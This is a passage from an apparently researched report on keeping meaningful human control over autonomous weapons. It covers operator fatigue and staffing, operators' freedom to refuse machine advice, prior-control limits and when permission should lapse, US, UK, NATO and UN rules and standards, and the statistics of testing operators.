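Training cannot keep people attentive to a quiet screen indefinitely. Puscas reports that some people sustain attention better than others, so selection helps. But she also reports that error rates rise with time in repetitive or supervisory work, even among well-chosen, well-trained people. She sets no maximum watch length, so a project would have to find its own. For example, if operators in a trial miss 4 per cent of planted errors in the first hour, 5 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third, the limit should be two hours.

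That limit affects crew size. A seat staffed day and night needs 168 hours of cover a week. Suppose an operator is scheduled for 40 hours a week, loses 8 of them to leave, sickness and routine training, and needs two days to requalify after a software update.

| Rule | Hours at the screen per person per week | People per seat |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 32 | 5.25 |
| Requalify every four weeks | 28 | 6 |
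| Requalify every two weeks | 24 | 7 |
| Requalify every two weeks, with watches of two hours on and two off | 12 | 14 |

When a supplier promises improvements every two weeks, the buyer will need more staff to cover watches while operators requalify. If the budget doesn't include them, commanders will be tempted to skip requalification or lengthen watches.

Adding a second operator to a busy crew can cut waiting times by much more than half. In the earlier queue calculation, with nine drones and 45 seconds per decision, attack requests waited an average of 93 seconds for a single operator. Two operators who each take half of the drones cut the wait to about 23 seconds. Two who share a single queue cut it to about 6 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog.

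The second person could instead check the first. The AutoPractices Project suggests having several operators review a targeting decision, or slowing the pace of operations. If each of two reviewers misses one wrong label in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss one in a hundred. But if half of each reviewer's misses would fool anyone looking at the same screen, both miss about one in nineteen. Reviewers therefore need different evidence. A commander also has to decide in advance whether the second operator is there for speed or for checking, since the same person can't do both when the pace is high.

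An overloaded operator will have difficulty asking for relief, so someone else needs the job of noticing the overload and the authority to relieve the operator. Whoever takes over must be qualified on the current software and already following the situation. Otherwise, the attack requests pass to someone who knows less about them.

### Freedom to refuse

Participants in NATO's HFM-322 workshop said operators must be able to reject the machine's advice without blame, a condition that simulators cannot provide. Otherwise an operator may pass every drill and still approve whatever the machine recommends.

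Blaming operators for mistaken refusals is a serious risk because even a good operator's refusals will usually be mistaken. Suppose a machine labels targets correctly 95 per cent of the time, and an operator rejects 95 per cent of its wrong labels and accepts 90 per cent of its right ones. In 1,000 labels, she rejects about 48 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so two out of three refusals are errors. A commander who judges each refusal by its outcome will conclude that she should trust the machine more, and will teach her to accept the wrong labels she now catches.

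The pressure may also come from standing orders. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the Patriot's automated settings before the 2003 shootdowns. If procedures require operators to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, Kahn and colleagues hold the senior officers who wrote those procedures responsible, rather than attributing the result to operator bias.

Operators cannot have total immunity for refusals, since someone who refuses everything leaves the base undefended. A commander can judge a refusal by what the operator could see at the time, and review as many approvals as refusals so that operators cannot avoid questions by approving. A tester could check whether operators believe the promise of immunity by running the same drill twice, once with the commander listening. If they reject noticeably fewer planted errors when the commander is listening, they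 do not believe it.

### When training becomes an excuse

A supplier whose display misleads operators has an interest in proposing a longer training course rather than fixing the display. The buyer pays for the course, and when an operator misses the next wrong label, her training record can be used to argue that she should have known better. She is then close to becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over.

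Puscas argues that interface design cannot make up for poor training. CSET warns that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users" into obvious errors, and recommends better design and procedures along with training. These are reasons to use both training and design, but a project with a fixed budget still needs to know which to fund.

Drill results can help show whether operators need more training or the system needs to change. If one operator misses many planted errors that others catch, that operator needs more training. If most of the crew miss the same error, the procedure or the display is probably at fault, and *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* recommends systemic changes, such as a checklist. The gains from training also level off. Suppose operators reject 70 per cent of wrong labels after one day of training, 84 per cent after three days,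 86 per cent after five and still 86 per cent after ten. If the requirement is 95 per cent, the supplier has to change the screen, the pace or the number of drones.

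## Can control be exercised before the mission?

Jamming, speed or sheer numbers can make real-time control impossible, as can radio silence kept to hide the crew's position. Even a well-trained operator can then do nothing after launch. The only control left is *prior control*, the limits that people set before the mission on where, when and against what the weapon may act.

### Limits, abort conditions and work agreements

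Governments at the Geneva talks have provisionally agreed on a list of such limits in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. States should limit the types of target a weapon can attack, how long and where it operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, for example by learning during use. People should be able to switch it off in time, or it should disable itself.

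With the Harpy, a geographic boundary can keep the munition away from a hospital. A time limit keeps the commander's information about the area from getting too old, and targeting radar emissions rules out buses. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage if the other limits fail.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects that the drafters deleted a call for effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. The draft still includes a call for those people to be able to "adequately" anticipate the effects. A commander might be able to do that from trial statistics alone, without knowing why the weapon selects one vehicle over another.

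*Abort conditions* make a weapon stop when, for instance, smoke blocks its camera. A *work agreement* sets out what the machine may do alone, what it must report and when it must ask. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a commander who sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle. She picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must notify her, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this but is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the change partway through.

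That is sensible for an ambulance, because stopping could kill the patient. In a weapon, the same behaviour would loosen the limits when nobody could check them. A work agreement therefore has to specify what happens when a question goes unanswered. For a weapon, the default should be to hold fire, except perhaps when it is defending an occupied ship or base against incoming missiles.

### Devitt's advance control directives

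In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an *advance control directive*, in which a commander would authorise a machine's future actions. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The control directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the permitted missions, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is accountable for each function, and what the machine must record.

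The planning matters more than the directive itself. A team of commanders, lawyers and technical experts would rehearse the mission in simulation at a speed people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that acts faster than anyone can think and speeding up an undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. Devitt also draws on medical consent, arguing that just as a patient misled by doctors has not validly agreed to a treatment, a commander given only part of the facts cannot be morally responsible for what follows. If so, the directive should include the supplier's list of known failures.

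Devitt acknowledges that care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and few conversations go deep enough to cover the possibilities. She answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not change its mind. But conditions on the ground can still change. The analogy also tends to hide that patients sign directives about their own bodies, whereas commanders make decisions about people who have had no say.

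Devitt claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified in some case, it should have a directive that sets out why. She does not endorse any particular weapon.

### Five patterns of control

*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) argues that control is meaningful only if people have the mental resources to exercise it and the machine is predictable enough in the setting where it operates. The paper describes five team design patterns.

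| Pattern | How people control the machine | What they need | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person directs or supervises it as it acts | Situation awareness | Small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team does so | Awareness that is complete across the team, though each member has only a part | Reaper drone, with a pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and analyst |
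| Prior | They give precise instructions and have no contact afterwards | *Anticipatory awareness*: foreseeing every morally important situation | Harpy |
| Goal-based | They set a goal, and the machine chooses its actions | Anticipatory awareness, and an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | "Slaughterbots", fictional drones that hunt people by their faces |
| Human-machine teaming | They work with it and communicate when necessary | Justified trust | Soldiers and robot dogs searching a house |

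Goal-based control can be as ordinary as entering a destination into a navigation system. The driver knows the roads and knows that the system follows traffic rules, so the route is rarely a surprise, even if the driver doesn't understand the algorithm. The user of a slaughterbot would have to know how it treats lookalikes, half-hidden faces and bystanders in every likely situation, and van Diggelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could. They judged human-machine teaming not yet feasible because machines made poor teammates. That judgment may soon be outdated, but a unit would still need time to learn whether its trust in the machines was justified.

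They advise designers to stay near the top of the table unless there is a compelling reason to move down, such as the need for speed or silence, bad radio links or large numbers. Unpredictable or risky tasks are a reason to stay at the top. These reasons conflict in a city where the enemy is jamming the radio. Real-time control needs the radio link and prior control needs a predictable place, so neither is available.

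### Restrict the weapon or improve the team

In such a city, the remaining option is not to use the weapon autonomously. In the chapter *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen and colleagues recommend restricting autonomy to settings that people specify beforehand. Crews use the Goalkeeper gun's autonomous mode only on open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Armed ground robots might be acceptable on an open battlefield but not in a town. The chapter uses the idea of a moral operating domain, and for some weapons that domain may contain no settings, which amounts to a ban.

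Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, point out that such a domain is useful only to the extent that people can describe the conditions in it. This is harder in complex surroundings, which contain too many unknowns, than in simpler ones. A market town, for example, might take far longer to describe than the open sea, and the description could be out of date within days.

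Where a machine keeps some autonomy, the chapter recommends improving the teamwork between people and machine. People should make as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, while they have time to think, and use real-time control for last-minute adjustments, when they can see more. To explore this, the researchers put eight soldiers on a treadmill in virtual reality to search for victims of an explosion with an unarmed robot dog. Some soldiers said that control mattered, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's activities. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The researchers suggested putting more effort into prior control to reduce the load. The study gives a reason to test that idea, but eight people's impressions of a virtual robot do not show that it works.

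### One patrol under two patterns

Both papers use the example of a surveillance drone over a village, which makes it easy to compare the patterns.

Under real-time control, the drone flies itself while an operator watches the video. When civilians appear, she decides whether to stay low for a thorough search or climb to protect their privacy. If the camera shows people 300 metres ahead and the drone flies at 15 metres per second, she has 20 seconds to notice them, decide and steer. She also has to predict what the drone will do in that time, and she needs the radio link to hold.

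Under prior control, a commander plots a low route that avoids the village's sacred buildings, then has no further contact with the drone. He has to anticipate the whole flight, including where people will be in an hour and whether the map shows every shrine. If a funeral procession is on the route, the drone will follow its instructions and fly low over the mourners. Van Diggelen's team counts this as a possible loss of human control, because the commander failed to anticipate the procession.

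He could add a rule that the drone must not fly low over civilians, as the chapter suggests. This would protect the procession only if the drone recognised the mourners as civilians, so he must predict the drone's mistakes as well as the village's habits. Mourners under umbrellas might not look like people from above. The rule moves the mission some way towards goal-based control because it relies on the drone to recognise civilians. If the drone carried a missile, the same mistake could kill people as well as invade their privacy.

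### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". Their best argument is that armies long ago solved the same problem with human subordinates. Under *mission command*, which NATO has adopted as its command philosophy, a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to proceed. A general is still considered in command of a lieutenant who is out of radio contact and chooses a different bridge. Requiring that somebody always be able to step in gives an enemy a reason to attack the radio link and gives up the speed that autonomy offers. Responsibility would follow the chain of command, as it already does for human units.

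This argument is persuasive against a rule that only live supervision counts as control, which is roughly how Hepworth and colleagues define it. But the NATO research group HFM-330 already includes choices made in advance in its description of control, so the disagreement is partly about what "control" means.

Devitt and Hepworth and colleagues disagree about what the machine may do with its orders. Devitt treats command as authorising a bounded set of actions. Hepworth and colleagues have the machine work from the commander's intent, and let it split the mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. That depends on the machine understanding what the commander wants. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot share in mutual trust and that researchers have yet to define or measure its understanding of a mission. A lieutenant would know to avoid a funeral that no order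 had mentioned, and could face a court martial for ignoring it. The ambulance story is a poor test of the idea for weapons because an ambulance does not choose whom to attack.

### Who will be there when it strikes?

The most serious objection to prior control is that a decision made hours earlier cannot take account of the people present at the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because that is the last moment at which anyone can make the legal judgment. The user must therefore be sure that every possible strike will be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. For example, a truck that soldiers have borrowed is a lawful target only while they are using it, and another truck of the same shape may be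 carrying refugees.

Defenders of prior control can reply that artillery has always raised this question. Gunners fire at places they cannot see, sometimes on a plan fixed hours earlier, and a shell may take a minute to land. If a bus arrives in that minute, nobody can call the shell back. The law does not forbid artillery for that reason, but it requires commanders to take care.

The reply holds for small areas and short times. A gunner chooses the place and the moment, so an observer can check that place shortly beforehand. The user of a loitering munition fixes neither, and so has to forecast conditions on every road in the search area for as long as the munition flies. The difference is one of degree, but it is large when the forecast must cover a hundred square kilometres for two hours instead of one crossroads for one minute.

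Mines are a closer comparison, and they weaken the case for prior control. Soldiers choose where to lay a mine, but it explodes when someone steps on it. Mines are so bad partly because their owner's permission to detonate never expires. The ICRC regards them as simple autonomous weapons. States first restricted them and then, after seeing the harm to civilians, agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. However, according to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), that month's Geneva draft left mines outside its description of autonomous weapons.

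### When should permission lapse?

A requirement for prior control should therefore cover how well the commander can predict the situation, how fast it may change and when permission ends. In their chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues propose measuring whether people who exercise prior control "can predict the moral context with sufficient accuracy". As with NATO's drafts, a project has to set a value for "sufficient".

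The rate of change is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose observers have counted how often civilian vehicles enter an empty search area, and that the vehicles arrive at random. The table gives the chance that at least one has entered since a person last looked.

| A vehicle enters, on average, every | Chance after 30 minutes | Chance after 2 hours | Time until the chance reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
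| 10 hours | 5% | 18% | 31 minutes |
| 2 hours | 22% | 63% | 6 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 86% | Almost 100% | 46 seconds |

If a project accepts a 5 per cent chance that the picture is out of date, permission in the quietest area lasts 31 minutes. That time has to be counted from when a person last looked at the area, not from launch. If the picture is 10 minutes old at launch and the flight takes 15 minutes, the munition has 6 minutes left to search. Halving the area would roughly double the 31 minutes if traffic is spread evenly.

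Van Diggelen and colleagues say the Harpy's two-hour limit helps its user anticipate events. By this standard, two hours would suit only an area that civilian vehicles enter no more than about once every 39 hours. A project might accept a higher figure for the Harpy, since a passing car emits no radar signals and is in danger only near a radar, but it would have to justify that figure.

The requirement might read:

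> The weapon SHALL stop searching [31] minutes after a person last saw the search area, and SHALL NOT extend its time, area or list of targets by itself. Before each rehearsal, the commander SHALL list the situations that would make an attack wrong. At most [1] rehearsal in [20] SHALL produce one that is not on the list.

A commander could satisfy the second part by writing "civilians may be anywhere", so the project also needs a rule against launching if the list contains a likely situation that the weapon cannot recognise. The traffic count is also weak because it describes past weeks, and a quiet road can fill with refugees in an hour when the front moves. Such news should end the permission early if the link works; otherwise, the project needs a shorter limit.

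The target's status can also change, and the shorter of the two times should set the limit. A warship is a military target by its nature, so the limit depends on who is near it. A soldier, however, can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds, as the ICRC points out in arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A permission that short would expire before most munitions arrived.

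## What do existing military rules and standards require?

Suppliers have to meet a requirement for human control, such as making a weapon's permission lapse after 31 minutes, only once a government puts it into a contract or a law. Governments have mostly published principles instead. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's coalition partners alone have three policy formulas. Most of the exact numbers are in engineering standards that predate the debate over autonomous weapons and cover things like how fast a computer should respond to a key press.

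### The American directive

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds everyone in the department who commissions, tests or uses an autonomous weapon. Manufacturers have to follow it only if their contracts require it. The version that took effect in January 2023 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

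The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" dates from the 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the 2023 version kept the phrase unchanged and that it was central to the American position at the UN. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, wrote that the phrase still lacked a clear definition.

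The directive's vagueness and the blanks in NATO's drafts can both be defended on the grounds that no single level would suit every weapon. Unlike the directive, though, the drafts require each project to write down its own figure.

Its requirements for how the weapon behaves and what the operator sees are more concrete. The hypothetical robot guarding a fuel depot shows what each would involve.

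| Duty | At the depot | What the directive leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface, for instance because it shows which actions are theirs and which are the machine's | "Robot will fire in 15 seconds unless you cancel" | How many operators must understand it, and how quickly |
| The interface gives transparent feedback on system status | The robot's mode and the state of the radio link | Whether "status" includes the reasons for a label |
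| Operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | A stop procedure that they have practised | How fast the robot must stop |
| The weapon finishes an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stops or asks the operator | The robot does not follow an intruder past the fence | How long and how large |

A tester can check the last duty by sending a target across the boundary. A display can meet the status duty without explaining a label, which is the same gap as in NATO's draft on understanding the system. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those personnel could be engineers at a distant depot.

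The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise appropriate judgment, but it sets no pass mark. The services must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, including what an enemy might do to it.

The testing rules are stricter about software than about people. Weapons must undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational trials, any change to the system must be tested to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. If the change creates a new operating state, that state may need its own trials. In the earlier example, new software made the depot robot's errors occur with people crouching in clear weather instead of in fog. The directive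 would require the army to retest the robot but not to requalify the operator.

The directive does not mention workload. It also leaves the numbers to be set later, making an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Those thresholds cover the machine's performance, and the directive requires none for the person monitoring it.

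### Who has to pass the review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training support appropriate judgment. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring evidence about people. The depot robot would need this review because it can fire at people on its own. Moving it to a village would probably require another review, since a substantially different operating environment can take a weapon outside its original approval.

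The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships and vehicles against incoming munitions from this review, and that exemption would cover the Phalanx. It also exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Their software may find, identify and prioritise possible targets, provided the operator keeps control of the selection. Operator B's drones would probably qualify, because none of them fires until he presses the button. His nominal control would therefore exempt his system from the only review of whether people can exercise judgment with it. The requirements for interfaces, training and testing would still apply.

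The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only the review, so the weapon must still have an understandable interface and go through testing.

There is little public evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still discloses little about specific weapons in the process.

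The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms or anything that is not a weapon system. A program that only lists suspects for bombing, as Lavender reportedly did, might therefore fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, would treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would bring such programs under the directive.

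### The rewrite

The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update it. CSIS notes that the memorandum also requires an annual review, the first fixed revision cycle the policy has had. Annual revision would help if each edition added figures from the latest trials, but the designer of a weapon that takes six years to build could have to work to six different versions.

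NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress worry the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input. It also says the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI. That is accurate, but the 2023 version does require rigorous tests of weapons that use AI.

A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill, approved in June 2026, would put more of this into law. It would require weapons to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that restores manual control. Operators would get "adequate" monitoring data, and the weapon would record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would also have to log failures and near misses. Those logs would be valuable to designers because near misses are much more common than disasters.

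Liang thought the Senate draft's path through Congress was uncertain, and the House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion. The Senate draft would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two thirds. Canellas and Haga objected to the same word, "adequate," when Article 36 used it.

### What the engineering standards measure

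American military standards bind a supplier when a contract cites them, and the buyer can usually tailor them. MIL-STD-1472 sets design criteria for equipment that people operate, including the size and spacing of controls, the legibility of displays and the weights people may have to lift. Its 1999 edition allowed a computer 0.1 seconds to respond to a key press and 2 seconds to report an error.

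A tester can check these requirements with a ruler or a stopwatch, and ignoring them can be fatal, for example if a stop button is too small for a gloved hand. They cover the machine's response time but not the time the operator has to decide. Operator B's screen could meet every one of them, with clear lettering and buttons that respond instantly, and still leave him eight seconds to decide about the minibus.

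MIL-STD-46855 governs the human engineering process and is more directly relevant to meaningful human control. It requires the contractor to analyse the mission, divide functions between people and machines, and then study each critical task in detail. For each task, analysts record the information the operator needs, the information available, the decision, the action and the time involved. They also compare individual and crew workload with performance criteria.

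An honest analysis of this kind would have shown that Operator B cannot check the label and is busy 89 per cent of the time. But the standard sets no workload limit, such as 70 per cent, so a project that set its own limit at 90 per cent could accept his workload. The standard also works only if the programme office buying the system treats the analysis as more than paperwork.

### Grading software by the chance to intervene

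MIL-STD-882, the system-safety standard that Directive 3000.09 cites, is the only one of these documents that classifies software by whether a person could intervene. Edition E has five categories, and the right-hand column shows how much scrutiny software in each category gets when a failure could kill someone.

| Category | What the software does | Scrutiny when a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
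| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
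| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent an accident | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing related to safety | None |

Giving a supervisor time to intervene moves the software from category 1 to category 2, but when lives are at stake this does not ease the requirements on the supplier. That is sensible, because a veto can be of little use. The requirements start to ease at category 3, where someone else has to complete the command.

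An assessor could mistake Operator B's approval for an independent safeguard, which would let the supplier skip the analysis of the code that labels a minibus as an enemy vehicle. A careful assessor would refuse to count it, because Operator B sees only the information the software had and so is not independent. But the standard does not specify how many seconds a person needs or provide a test of whether that person could notice the error.

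The standard also ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Designers should first try to eliminate it, then reduce it by design, then add protective devices, then warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. A supplier should therefore try to redesign a misleading display before relying on longer training to compensate for it.

### Human readiness

Engineers often rate a technology from 1 to 9 by how close it is to use. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a matching scale, the Human Readiness Levels, as the American national standard ANSI/HFES 400. It rates how ready a technology is for people to use. Levels 1 to 3 run from basic research on human performance to requirements for the system. At levels 4 to 6, teams test designs in increasingly realistic models and simulations. At level 7, representative users test the actual hardware and software in the operational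 environment. Level 8 adds testing and approval in mission operations, and level 9 is successful use with continued monitoring.

The scale reveals a common problem, a reliable machine with an untested crew. If a drone's software is at technology level 8 but its operator's job is at human level 4, a buyer who sees both numbers can hold up the contract. Buyers do not have to check, because the standard is voluntary unless a contract cites it. The level also measures progress through testing, and each project sets its own pass marks. A crew that wrongly approved 8 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets could still reach human level 8 if the project had set its limit at 10 per cent.

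### Britain and the European Defence Agency

In its 2022 AI policy, Britain's defence ministry promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean live supervision or limits set beforehand.

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for staff. Organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and projects must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones to higher levels for approval. The directive binds the ministry, and suppliers through their contracts, to a process that names the people responsible. This is an advantage over the American wording because someone inside the project has to sign off on the risk. However, the directive does not specify how many seconds an operator must have to make a decision. The closest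 thing to a specification is the drafts that Boardman and McNeish published for NATO, which leave the figures blank.

The human-factors annex of the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) sets no requirements. It describes a fictional drone operator who has to stop armoured personnel carriers and has used the drone's autonomous mode only twice before. She keeps the mode off while flying over her own troops because the software cannot tell friend from foe when both sides use similar vehicles. She then turns it on, confirms the mode and the target, and loses the video several hundred metres from the carrier. If that distance is 300 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, she cannot intervene during the last 12 seconds of the flight.

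The working group concludes that control over those seconds has to come "before the loop", from rules of engagement and priorities agreed in advance. The group would also show operators which mode the drone is in, when they can take over and how likely the drone is to hit the target in current conditions. Training would cover the AI's weaknesses and change with the software. The annex lists lower workload among the benefits of such a drone and higher workload among the harms. Both are plausible, because the extra data helps while the link works, but the operator has to guess what is happening when it fails.

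One of the annex's questions is whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same vehicle or find another. Under the American directive, a drone that homes in only on the carrier the operator picked is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it is designed to pick a replacement, it is an autonomous weapon. A few lines of code determine which rules apply, and the operator's screen would not show the difference.

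### Geneva

The UN expert group's draft text describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with the law of armed conflict. The phrase combines Britain's "context-appropriate", the United States' "judgement" and campaigners' "control". The draft explains it mainly by listing limits to set before a mission. The group's agreed 2023 report also called for "appropriate training and instructions" for operators. None of these measures is quantified or binding yet.

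At the review conference in November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, wanted to start negotiating rules. Decisions at the conference need consensus, so one country can block them. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Delegates had to talk informally instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

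Governments settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons, with the expert group reporting back in 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding. France wanted a hybrid with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" without insisting on a binding protocol. ABC News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might be half empty. Designers are therefore unlikely to get a binding requirement from the Geneva talks before 2028, and any text will probably be only as demanding as the most reluctant government allows.

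### What each document covers

In the table, **N** marks a number and **T** marks a test or analysis that the document calls for. The only numbers are in MIL-STD-1472, and none of them limits how fast or how often a person has to decide about a target.

| Document and its force | Time | Information | Workload | Training | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version: binds the US defence department | Attack ends within the intended time **T** | Feedback on system status **T** | – | Services certify operators' training **T** | Readily understandable; clear ways to activate and deactivate **T** |
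| MIL-STD-1472: binds if the contract cites it | Computer's response time **N** | Legible displays **N** | Physical loads only **N** | – | Size and spacing of controls **N** |
| MIL-STD-46855: binds if the contract cites it | Timing of critical tasks **T** | Needed against available **T** | Compared with the project's own criteria **T** | Skills each task needs | Trials with users **T** |
| MIL-STD-882: binds if the contract cites it | Whether anyone has time to intervene | Role of the software's information in decisions | – | A last resort | Warnings, after safer design |
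| Human Readiness Levels: voluntary | Left to the project | Left to the project | Left to the project | Left to the project | Trials with representative users **T** |
| JSP 936: binds the UK defence ministry | Left to the project | People understand the system and its outputs | Left to the project | Suitably qualified staff | Left to the project |
| European Defence Agency annex: advice | Decisions made before the link fails | Drone's chance of success | Named as a risk | Limits of the AI; updated with the software | Mode, and when people can take over |
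| UN draft text: not in force | Limit on how long the weapon operates | People can anticipate the effects | – | Appropriate training and instructions (2023 report) | Means to switch off in time |

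## How could a requirement for control be tested?

Several military documents call for trials with operators, but none contains a figure for how many trials are enough or how many mistakes operators may make. A project can work out both for a requirement like this one:

> Trained operators SHALL stop at least 95 per cent of wrong target nominations in time.

### From words to a pass mark

To test a requirement that trained operators stop wrong nominations in time, testers must first define its terms. A *nomination* is the machine's proposal that something is a target. "Trained" can mean that the operator has passed the drill on the current software. "Wrong" covers a school minibus labelled "enemy vehicle", and should also cover a hostile intruder who is now surrendering. "Stop" should mean that the weapon held fire. If the operator pressed cancel but the radio link lost the signal, testers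 should count a failure to stop it. "In time" means before the last moment a command can reach the weapon. The trial also needs a minimum rate for accepting correct nominations.

Testers cannot observe operators' true success rate, but they can calculate how likely operators who fall short are to pass. Suppose the true rate is 95 per cent and the trials are independent. The chance of stopping two wrong nominations in a row is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. For 58 in a row it is 5.1 per cent, and for 59 it is 4.8 per cent. If testers require 59 successes out of 59, operators who are no better than 95 per cent will pass less than one time in twenty. Engineers call this showing 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss.

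A test that allows no misses also fails many good operators. Allowing a few misses is fairer but takes more trials.

| Trials | Misses allowed | Chance that operators who stop 98% will pass |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan 59 trials but extend the test to 93 after one miss, they give the operators a second chance, and those whose true success rate is exactly 95 per cent will pass 7.5 per cent of the time. The result applies only to the conditions tested. If the requirement has to hold by day and by night, in clear air and in smoke, the testers need 59 trials in each of the four combinations, 236 in all.

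A project needs a limit on the total number of wrong attacks as well as a required percentage of mistakes caught, because even a small percentage missed can mean many people killed. If Lavender did wrongly mark some 3,700 people in Gaza, analysts who caught 95 per cent of those mistakes would have let about 185 through, and analysts who caught 99 per cent would have let through about 37. To stay within the limit, the project may need a higher percentage or fewer nominations.

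### Sixty trials that count as 27

The simplest way to get 59 independent trials is to give 59 operators one wrong nomination each. Few units can spare 59 people, so a project might ask 12 operators to judge five each, which makes 60. But one person's trials are not independent, because an operator who skipped the second camera on the first vehicle will probably skip it on the next.

Statisticians measure this resemblance as a correlation between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.3 and operators miss 5 per cent of wrong nominations on average. Someone who has just missed one will then miss the next about a third of the time. A standard formula shows how many independent trials the results are worth:

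> Effective trials = total trials / (1 + (trials per operator − 1) × correlation)

Twelve operators with five trials each give 60 trials, equivalent to about 27 independent ones (60 / 2.2). With no misses, 27 independent trials support a success rate of just under 90 per cent, so the project has not shown a rate of 95 per cent.

| Wrong nominations per operator | Operators needed for 59 effective trials | Total trials |
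|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 5 | 26 | 130 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |

Longer sessions add less and less information. At this correlation, the trials from one operator never give more information than 3.3 independent trials would, so 12 operators never give more than 40 independent trials would.

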